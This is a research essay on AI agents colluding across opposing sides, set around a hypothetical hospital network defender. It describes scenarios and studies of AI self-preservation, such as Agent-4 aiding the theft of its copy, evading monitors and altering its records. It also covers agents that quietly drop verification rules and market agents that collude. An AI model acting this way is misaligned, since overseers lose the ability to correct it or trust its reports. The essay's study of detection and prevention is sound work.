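A follow-up scenario from 2026, which two members of the *AI 2027* team helped plan, is closer to the hospital case because it begins with a defending agent. OpenBrain's Agent-4 helps guard the company's network and expects its owners to shut it down once they discover its real aims. When Chinese hackers try to steal a copy of it, Agent-4 lets them succeed and covers their tracks without their knowledge.

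In the scenario, the rival AI at DeepCent already runs most of the company, including its security. It starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks to them while evading DeepCent's monitoring. The two systems decide to cooperate, and hundreds of thousands of copies of both are soon working throughout the company. Neither can take power alone, so each has a reason to maintain the alliance. They later settle with a third, loyal American system, which tells the White House the terms.

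The theft isn't a settlement or a truce, because no one on the other side has agreed to anything at that point. Agent-4 helps the thieves because it wants a copy of itself to survive. A hospital's agent without that wish wouldn't have the same reason to let an intruder in. But even without a plan, it might ignore an intruder to avoid losing points for disruption.

In the follow-up, the American government also has Agent-4 and the loyal system examine each other. They don't collude, and the loyal system correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it casts enough doubt on the loyal system that human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president still orders Agent-4 shut down, but by then China has a copy. Opposing agents can therefore fail as a safeguard even when they don't collude.

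### Why rival systems might not reach a deal

In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen accepts that rival systems might want a deal but doubts they could carry one out. If Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, the weaker system can't easily tell whether their joint successor contains a trick. A used-car buyer has the same problem with a seller who knows the car's faults. The weaker system might demand a larger share to make up for the risk, and the stronger one might then prefer to fight.

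Merging their aims could be harder still. A neural network's aims aren't stored in a separate file that engineers can copy into another system. Gatlen estimates a 90.1% chance that extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values with over 99% accuracy would take more than a year, but describes the figure as an intuition, so the decimal place doesn't indicate real precision. A year is a long delay in a scenario where a better system appears every few months, and it would give human overseers more time to notice the attempt.

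Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that people or AI systems will already have learned how to give a superintelligence chosen aims, and argue that it could then follow a treaty just as well. Gradually replacing chips deters either side from backing out, but it doesn't show that Consensus-1 has the aims both sides agreed on. If the two systems can't check that, they may be enforcing a treaty that one of them has rigged.

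Gatlen also suggests a deal that wouldn't require the systems to merge their aims. Suppose a fight would destroy both systems half the time, leave Agent-5 in control 40% of the time and leave DeepCent-2 in control 10% of the time. They could instead draw lots, with an 80% chance of control for Agent-5 and 20% for DeepCent-2, and delete the loser, which would double each system's chance of control. Any lottery that gave Agent-5 between a 40% and 90% chance would leave both better off than fighting.

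However, the loser has good reason not to delete itself, and no stronger party can force it to. The two intruders or agents in a real network would face a milder form of this problem. They can end tacit cooperation at any time, which makes it easier to start than a deal that one side can't survive.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputes the claim that superintelligent systems would always collude. He calls his argument a "there-exists" argument against a "for-all" claim. He wants to show that collusion would fail under some arrangements of AI systems, so an example of another arrangement where it succeeds doesn't refute him.

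Drexler considers systems that answer questions, where some propose answers and others look for mistakes. Their operators can use different kinds of system, limit what each one knows and restrict how they communicate. They can also keep each model fixed and give it one question at a time, so that it has no history with the others. If they save a copy of a system, they can rerun it under many conditions to see when it lies. A very intelligent system should realise that trying to collude would be risky because others may expose it.

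His conditions depend on someone designing the whole arrangement. No one designs both sides of a cyber conflict, and the hospital's two agents meet some of the conditions that he thinks make collusion easier:

| What helps collusion | What Drexler would do instead | The hospital and the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Use many systems | Often only two |
| Partial collusion is enough | Let one honest system spoil it | Two are enough unless someone else is watching |
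| Similar systems | Use different systems with opposing aims | Opposing tasks, but possibly the same model |
| Free communication | Restrict the channels | The intruder is already inside the network and can leave messages |
| Repeated choices and visible actions | Ask single questions and limit what each system sees | Repeated meetings, but many hidden actions |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Withhold some of it | The intruder usually knows more |

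Some objections to Drexler apply even where one operator designs all the systems. Copies of a system might cooperate because each expects the others to reason as it does. Adding members can also help a conspiracy, which is one reason dictators keep their inner circles small. Drexler replies that operators should treat copies as a single source of information and use systems that really differ.

The Hugging Face attack supports his warning about copies, since nearly all the agents involved ran on one model and none alerted a human. No one knows whether a more varied group would have included an informer. If each of ten systems had a 20% chance of exposing a plot, the plot would stay secret about 11% of the time if they acted independently ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), but 80% of the time if they always made the same choice.

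Drexler has shown that collusion isn't a necessary result of high intelligence. But Yudkowsky's concern would still be justified for systems that are more alike than their operators think, or that communicate in ways they haven't foreseen. Neither argument shows how often real systems would collude.

### The forecast of more aggressive conflict

Hoffman (2021) describes almost the opposite danger, in which machine learning leads states to break into each other's networks earlier and more often. The study, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, was written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

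The forecast starts from a weakness of machine learning. A learned detector makes assumptions about what an attack looks like, and an attacker who finds a false assumption can get past it. Engineers can't simply patch the flaw as they would patch ordinary software, because retraining against one trick may open the way to another. Hoffman cites a security scientist's example of a detector that catches 99% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with 500 tries gets through at least once with probability

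$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

An attacker may not get 500 tries against a well-protected target. It then has a reason to break in long before any attack, while engineers are still training the defence, to find or plant a flaw. The defender also has a reason to break into the attacker's network, since it can best prepare its system if it knows which trick is coming. Each side may mistake the other's spying for preparation for an attack. In a crisis, a government might strike early because it fears that its defence has a hidden flaw, or that its own cyber weapon will stop working once the other side retrains.

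Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case and doesn't estimate its likelihood. The scenario assumes that leading states can build sophisticated automated defences and that the known weaknesses of machine learning will persist. If security researchers learned to make machine-learning systems robust, defenders would have less reason to break into other networks, but attackers might have more. The study predates the language-model agents that now carry out attacks.

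More recent accounts don't settle which side AI will favour. The NCSC found attack well ahead of defence in late 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to favour defence eventually, but cyberattacks hurt both sides in the second ending of their scenario. In that ending, American attacks slow DeepCent's research by about 25% at the end of 2027 and by 40% two months later, partly because the company spends so much time protecting itself.

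### Can states escalate while their agents collude?

States could grow more hostile while their AI agents cooperate, because the agents don't bear the same losses. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, an extreme case, the arms race is bad for both countries but gives both AI systems factories, robots and control of weapons. A government whose AI urged it to fight harder would probably take this as a sign of loyalty.

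Escalation could even make collusion easier. Hoffman expects states to steal or copy each other's defensive models to look for flaws. A system with a copy of its opponent could run it thousands of times to learn how it would respond to an offer. Program equilibrium requires much the same access. But the copy would also show how to beat the opponent, which might make fighting more attractive than a deal, and it would go out of date when the opponent retrained.

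A truce between agents could also cause a crisis between states. Suppose the defending agent in a power company's network has tolerated a quiet foreign agent for a year, and the company discovers the intruder during a dispute with the country that sent it. Officials could mistake the long-standing access to the power grid for preparation for an attack. They would have no reason to suspect that the two agents had merely settled into a routine that earned them good scores.

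Open conflict, however, could end such a truce, as raids did in the trenches. A government that ordered its agent to disable a particular server by midnight could easily check whether it had done so. Collusion is therefore most likely to survive in the long periods of spying between crises, when principals have trouble measuring what their agents achieve.

### How much a scenario can prove

A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent and reveal a step that a more abstract argument skips, but it can't show that the events are likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that "much of this is guesswork" and compare predicting superhuman systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They wrote in detail because a vague claim that the AI would find some way to win would have taught readers little.

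Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a scenario needed six independent steps, each with a 70% chance, the chance of all six happening would be about 12%. The real steps aren't independent, and a deal could come about in other ways, so this isn't an estimate for either scenario. The two scenarios also shouldn't count as separate evidence, because the follow-up borrowed Consensus-1 from the original. The follow-up's author was surprised by how similar the endings were, but couldn't say whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

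The experiments and incidents of 2026 bear on some of the assumptions behind a secret settlement:

| Assumption | Closest evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least one agent has lasting aims that its principal doesn't share | OpenAI's agents attacked a company to do better in a test, but no one showed that they wanted anything beyond the test |
| Opposing systems can communicate unnoticed | Those agents built their own channel, and OpenAI was slow to see the danger, but they were on the same side |
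| Both sides recognise that a deal beats fighting | Language-model agents bid low together after researchers explained how |
| An agent will hide the deal from its principal | Some models falsely denied accepting a secret tool in a card game |
| Each side can verify that the other will keep the deal | None |
| The deal survives when one side becomes much stronger | None |

The evidence is strongest for secret communication and false reports, which would matter even if no agent ever made a broader deal. Gatlen and Yudkowsky disagree most about the last two assumptions, and no evidence yet settles their disagreement. In Yao and colleagues' bidding games, larger groups cooperated only when agents could see each opponent's bids, but this is weak evidence on the question.

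Researchers could test a small part of the verification problem with current models. They could ask two language-model agents to write programs for FlipIt, let each program read the other, and see whether the agents invented a conditional truce without a hint. They could then let one agent disguise a cheating program and measure how often the other caught it. With equal costs, a detection rate of 15% would be enough to remove the gain from cheating, but only if the inspected program was the one the opponent ran.

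## Ways to prevent or detect collusion

A hospital can change what its own agent gains by leaving an intruder alone, even though it can't reprogram the intruder's agent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies a similar problem in firms, where a supervisor can make a secret deal with a worker.

### Outbidding the intruder

In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, and a supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. Apart from that report, the owner sees only that the parts arrived. If the owner can see every payment inside the firm, a fixed wage for the supervisor is a cheap way to get an honest report, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying. The owner can then pay the worker less when the supervisor reports more faulty parts.

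The worker can undermine this arrangement by secretly paying the supervisor. If a bad report would cost the worker £100, paying £50 for a good one leaves each of them £50 better off. Tirole concludes that the supervisor is useless if they can understate the faults and the owner learns nothing else about quality. In the version he published in 1986, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. The owner can then prevent the deal by paying the supervisor more than £100 for revealing the faults, because the worker would pay at most £100 to hide them.

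The defending agent is in the supervisor's position. Suppose it finds proof of an intrusion, and reporting it would lose the agent 10 points for the incident and 2 for two hours of downtime. Suppose also that the intruder, if left alone, adds 6 points a month to the agent's score by evicting rival intruders that would have caused six hours of downtime. If the intruder is going to leave after a month anyway, the hospital must offer more than 18 points for the proof. If the intruder could stay longer, the agent would also give up later favours, and the reward $r$ must satisfy

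$$r > 12 + \frac{6}{1-x},$$

where $x$ is again the weight the agent gives to the next round, here a month. With $x = 0.9$, the reward has to exceed 72 points.

Most of the 18 points only offset the hospital's own penalties. If the hospital stopped deducting points for incidents that the agent reported itself, any reward above 8 would suffice in the one-month case. The hospital also spends no money on points, so it can outbid an intruder more easily than Tirole's owner can outbid a worker. But a large reward gives an agent a reason to fabricate evidence, and the agent might even leave a weakness open to catch whoever used it. Staff would have to verify each find and check how the intruder got in.

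Tirole's model only partly fits a deal with an outside enemy. Evidence can still be hidden in return for a secret favour, but Tirole's owner also sets the worker's pay, and can shrink the bribe by making that pay depend less on the report. The hospital has no contract with the intruder, so it can reduce the intruder's stake only indirectly, for example by keeping fewer records on each machine. Reid and colleagues likewise find that the available controls depend on whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or nobody is in charge. A hospital governs both its defending agent and any agent that audits it, so the model fits a deal between those two much better.

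A reward for evidence also does nothing if the agent never looks for any. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to deals in which the supervisor stops monitoring. They show that the owner can ignore such deals if monitoring imposes little burden and is likely to find evidence. A thorough search of a hospital network often meets neither condition, since it can disrupt a ward and will usually find nothing.

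### Why agents stop checking

An agent can stop checking another agent's work even when nobody offers it a favour. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of that work. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject.

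The agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict and learn after each episode whether they were right. The other agent's work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it blindly earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. The agents follow the rule at first. After being told for a few episodes that their rejections were wrong, they write themselves notes that relax the rule, and then they start accepting the work.

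A penalty for accepting faulty work seems the obvious remedy. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a right verdict, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses a further $\lambda$ if it accepted faulty work. If the work is correct with probability $p$, blind acceptance still scores better whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.87$, the penalty must exceed about 11 to stop it. At $p = 0.99$, it must exceed 196, because faulty work is so rare that the agent seldom incurs the penalty. A defending agent gets similar feedback. If no intruder is present on 99 nights out of 100, the agent learns almost every time that a thorough search was unnecessary.

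Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on the evidence behind a verdict:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

When the log is missing, an agent now gets a higher reward for rejecting than for accepting, however reliable the other agent is. It gets an even higher reward for a correct verdict when the log is present, so it has no reason to reject everything. A fixed program checks whether the log arrived, so no language model has to judge the evidence. The researchers also rewarded the agents for completing their own tasks, because agents trained without this reward became worse at them.

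They trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of tasks. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the agents' success at their own tasks hardly changed. Where the log could fit through the channel, the trained agents still accepted 92% of the time after receiving it. Across both settings, they rejected 70.4% of faulty work, up from 25.0%.

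One of the tests suggests that this behaviour was not a truce. When the researchers paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69.0%, nearly the same as with an untrained partner (72.5%). It accepted blindly whether or not its partner did, so it wasn't returning a favour. Luo and colleagues call the behaviour collusion, but it looks more like two agents with the same bad habit. The researchers' training might not break up a deal that depends on retaliation.

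The method also needs a rule that a program can check. A hospital could automatically verify that its agent examined every server on a list, but not that it interpreted a strange log entry sensibly. Luo and colleagues tested the method only on pairs of agents in one environment, and they leave unanswered how well the training would carry over to other rules.

### Enforcement in a simulated market

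An outside enforcer can make collusion less profitable without changing the agents through training. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such enforcement in *Institutional AI*, using a market with two sellers and two products. Each seller chose how much of each product to make, and the two could collude by taking one product each. The sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model was paired both with itself and with other models.

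Some sellers had no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. In the remaining runs, a simple program looked for signs of collusion in the sellers' past output. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended the seller for a few rounds. Each condition had 90 runs:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
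| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The threat alone was rarely enough, since 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement included at least one warning or penalty. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers scored higher for collusion with the ban than without.

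The researchers measured collusion in almost the same way as the enforcer, by how far each seller specialised in one product and dominated it, so the sellers may have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. The 16% fall in profit suggests a real change in behaviour, but fines may explain part of the fall.

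The study also gives a condition for deterrence. If the enforcer detects collusion with probability $p$ and the penalty is $S$, $pS$ must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the earlier example of the hospital and the criminal gang, the quiet pattern improved the defending agent's score by 58 points a month. The penalty would have to be at least 580 points if the hospital had a 10% chance of noticing each month, or 116 points if it had a 50% chance.

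The enforcer in the market saw both sellers' output and could fine either of them. A hospital can penalise only its own agent, which may be enough because a truce requires both agents to cooperate. But the hospital sees much less than the enforcer did, so its main problem is how to raise the chance of detecting a truce.

### Planting intrusions

One way to raise that chance is to plant harmless intrusions and score the agent on whether it finds them. Suppose the hospital plants one on every tenth night. A thorough search finds 80% of them and loses the agent 10 points for disruption, while a routine check finds 20% and loses it nothing. If finding a planted intrusion instead of missing it is worth $V$ points, thorough searching scores better when

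$$0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.2) \times V > 10,$$

so $V$ must exceed about 167.

A thorough search now earns the defending agent points even if it finds no real intruder. In the formula for lasting restraint, $g \le qLx/(1-x)$, this raises $g$, the agent's gain from breaking a truce. It also lowers $L$, the agent's loss in each later round if the truce collapses, because heavy searching is no longer such a bad outcome for it.

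The support for planted intrusions is mostly theoretical. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) analyses chains of monitors who might shirk. In its cheapest contract, the first monitor is paid only if its report matches an independent signal, whatever the other monitors report. A planted intrusion gives the hospital such a signal, because the hospital already knows the right answer. Luo and colleagues didn't test network defence, but their results also suggest that agents can learn from a reward based on an outside check.

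Staff would have to design the planted intrusions, keep them harmless and remove them afterwards, and the extra searches would disrupt the wards. The intrusions must also resemble real ones, or the agent may learn to find only the tests. An agent that scores well could still be lenient towards one particular intruder.

### Reviewers from another developer

A second agent could review the defender's work, which would raise the hospital's chance of discovering a truce. If discovery carries a penalty, the review makes keeping a truce less valuable to the defender, which lowers $L$.

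After the Hugging Face attack, reviewing agents were too lenient towards agents that included copies of their own model, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different developer. The evidence that this would help is mixed. Different models colluded readily in the simulated markets. Luo and colleagues tested ten models from several companies in their checking game, and pairs of each model eventually accepted work without the log. This happened in 82% of episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% with Gemma 4 31B. Models from different developers can share a weakness if the same feedback produces it, so how the hospital scores the reviewer may matter more than who built it.

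One strict reviewer can still make a large difference. When only one agent in a pair had the new training, the share of episodes in which both accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 8.5%. The hospital would have to pay for the second agent and give another company access to sensitive logs, which that company could also leak.

### Rotating agents

Regularly replacing the defending agent lowers $x$, because the same two opponents are less likely to meet again. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, and offers this as a reason firms hire outside consultants and some civil servants move between posts. In the earlier example, the hospital needed a reward of more than 72 points when $x$ was 0.9. If it had an even chance of replacing the agent each month, $x$ would fall to 0.45 and a reward of 23 points would be enough.

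The evidence from AI agents is less encouraging. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs mostly stopped colluding when they met new rivals, but later relearned much of that behavior. Luo and colleagues cite Cahyono (2026), where agents kept accepting unchecked work even after the researchers had removed the incentive and replaced the partner. They also cite Shi and colleagues (2026), who found that limiting agents' memory reduced collusion. Rotation will therefore probably do little to prevent collusion if the new agent is a copy of the old one and inherits its notes, just as truces in the trenches survived when departing soldiers briefed their replacements.

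Clearing the notes removes a defending agent's knowledge of what normal activity looks like on its network. Without that knowledge, the agent will raise more false alarms and disconnect more machines that it should have left alone. The hospital could instead keep a description of the network that staff have checked and delete the agent's own conclusions about when to search.

### Telling the people affected

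A duty to tell patients about a theft lets them protect themselves. It also makes theft more expensive for the hospital, which gives the hospital a reason to score its agent on thefts discovered long after they happen. Such scoring would make a quiet pattern less attractive to the agent, and so lower $L$.

However, the duty to disclose a theft normally begins only when the hospital knows about it, so the duty can make the hospital less keen to find out. If the hospital deducted 50 points from its agent's score for the trouble of disclosure, the one-month reward for evidence in the earlier example would have to rise from 18 points to 68. A better rule would deduct nothing when the agent reports a theft promptly and penalise it heavily when a theft comes to light late.

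When Uber concealed its breach, the drivers needed a warning, but the prospect of scrutiny seems to have encouraged Sullivan to hide it. This is one case involving people, so it is weak evidence of how an AI agent would respond. Disclosure also costs money for letters and phone lines. Some patients will worry about thefts that never harm them, and an early announcement could alert the intruder before staff have removed it.

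### Signs of collusion in security records

To show collusion, economists look for high prices together with a punishment followed by a return to the old price, which Lee describes as the signature of collusion.

Regulators can also screen ordinary records for patterns that deserve a closer look. The enforcer in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market looked for sellers that changed output together, sellers whose output stayed unusually similar, and sellers that each took over one product. *Selling Wind* (2018), a study of wind-power producers, suggests comparing their output with wind forecasts, since a producer that generates less than the wind allows may be holding back to raise the price. Security records could contain similar signs, though each has an innocent explanation:

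| Sign in a market | Possible equivalent on a network | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers cut output at the same time | Searches and thefts decline together | A holiday or a quiet period |
| Sellers' output stays unusually similar | Light searches and small thefts hold steady for months | Both agents follow fixed schedules |
| Each seller takes over one product | The intruder stays on machines the defender rarely searches | Any intruder avoids well-guarded machines |
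| A producer generates less than the forecast | The agent finds fewer intrusions than similar hospitals do | The network is better protected |
| Sellers punish a price cut, then return to the old price | Thefts jump when searches intensify, then both return to their old level | The intruder rushed to take data before being caught, then failed to leave |

The return to the old level in the last row is the strongest evidence, because an intruder that expected eviction would have little reason to resume small thefts. But a hospital could look for most of these patterns only after finding an intruder and reconstructing the previous months from its logs. It would need logs that neither agent can alter, which Luo and colleagues also recommend as a source of evidence for training.

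A screen would also flag many networks with no truce. Suppose one network in 100 has a truce, and the screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Only about 14% of the flagged networks would have a truce.

An agent's notes may help detect collusion. Of the 100 untrained Qwen agents that Luo and colleagues examined, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. But Lee warns that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it reached its decision, and the collusive agents that Rose and colleagues studied almost never put their coordination into words. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that coordination can look exactly like harmless interaction even to someone who sees every message.

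Competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement, as Lee notes, but a hospital can replace an agent simply because it misses too many planted intrusions. Knowing why the agent missed them would still help the hospital choose a remedy. To find out, it could order the agent to search thoroughly on randomly chosen nights, with no penalty for disruption. If the agent then quickly found an intruder that had been there for months, it probably had the skill all along but lacked a reason to look. It might have been keeping a truce or avoiding the penalty, but in either case the hospital should start by changing how it scores the agent.
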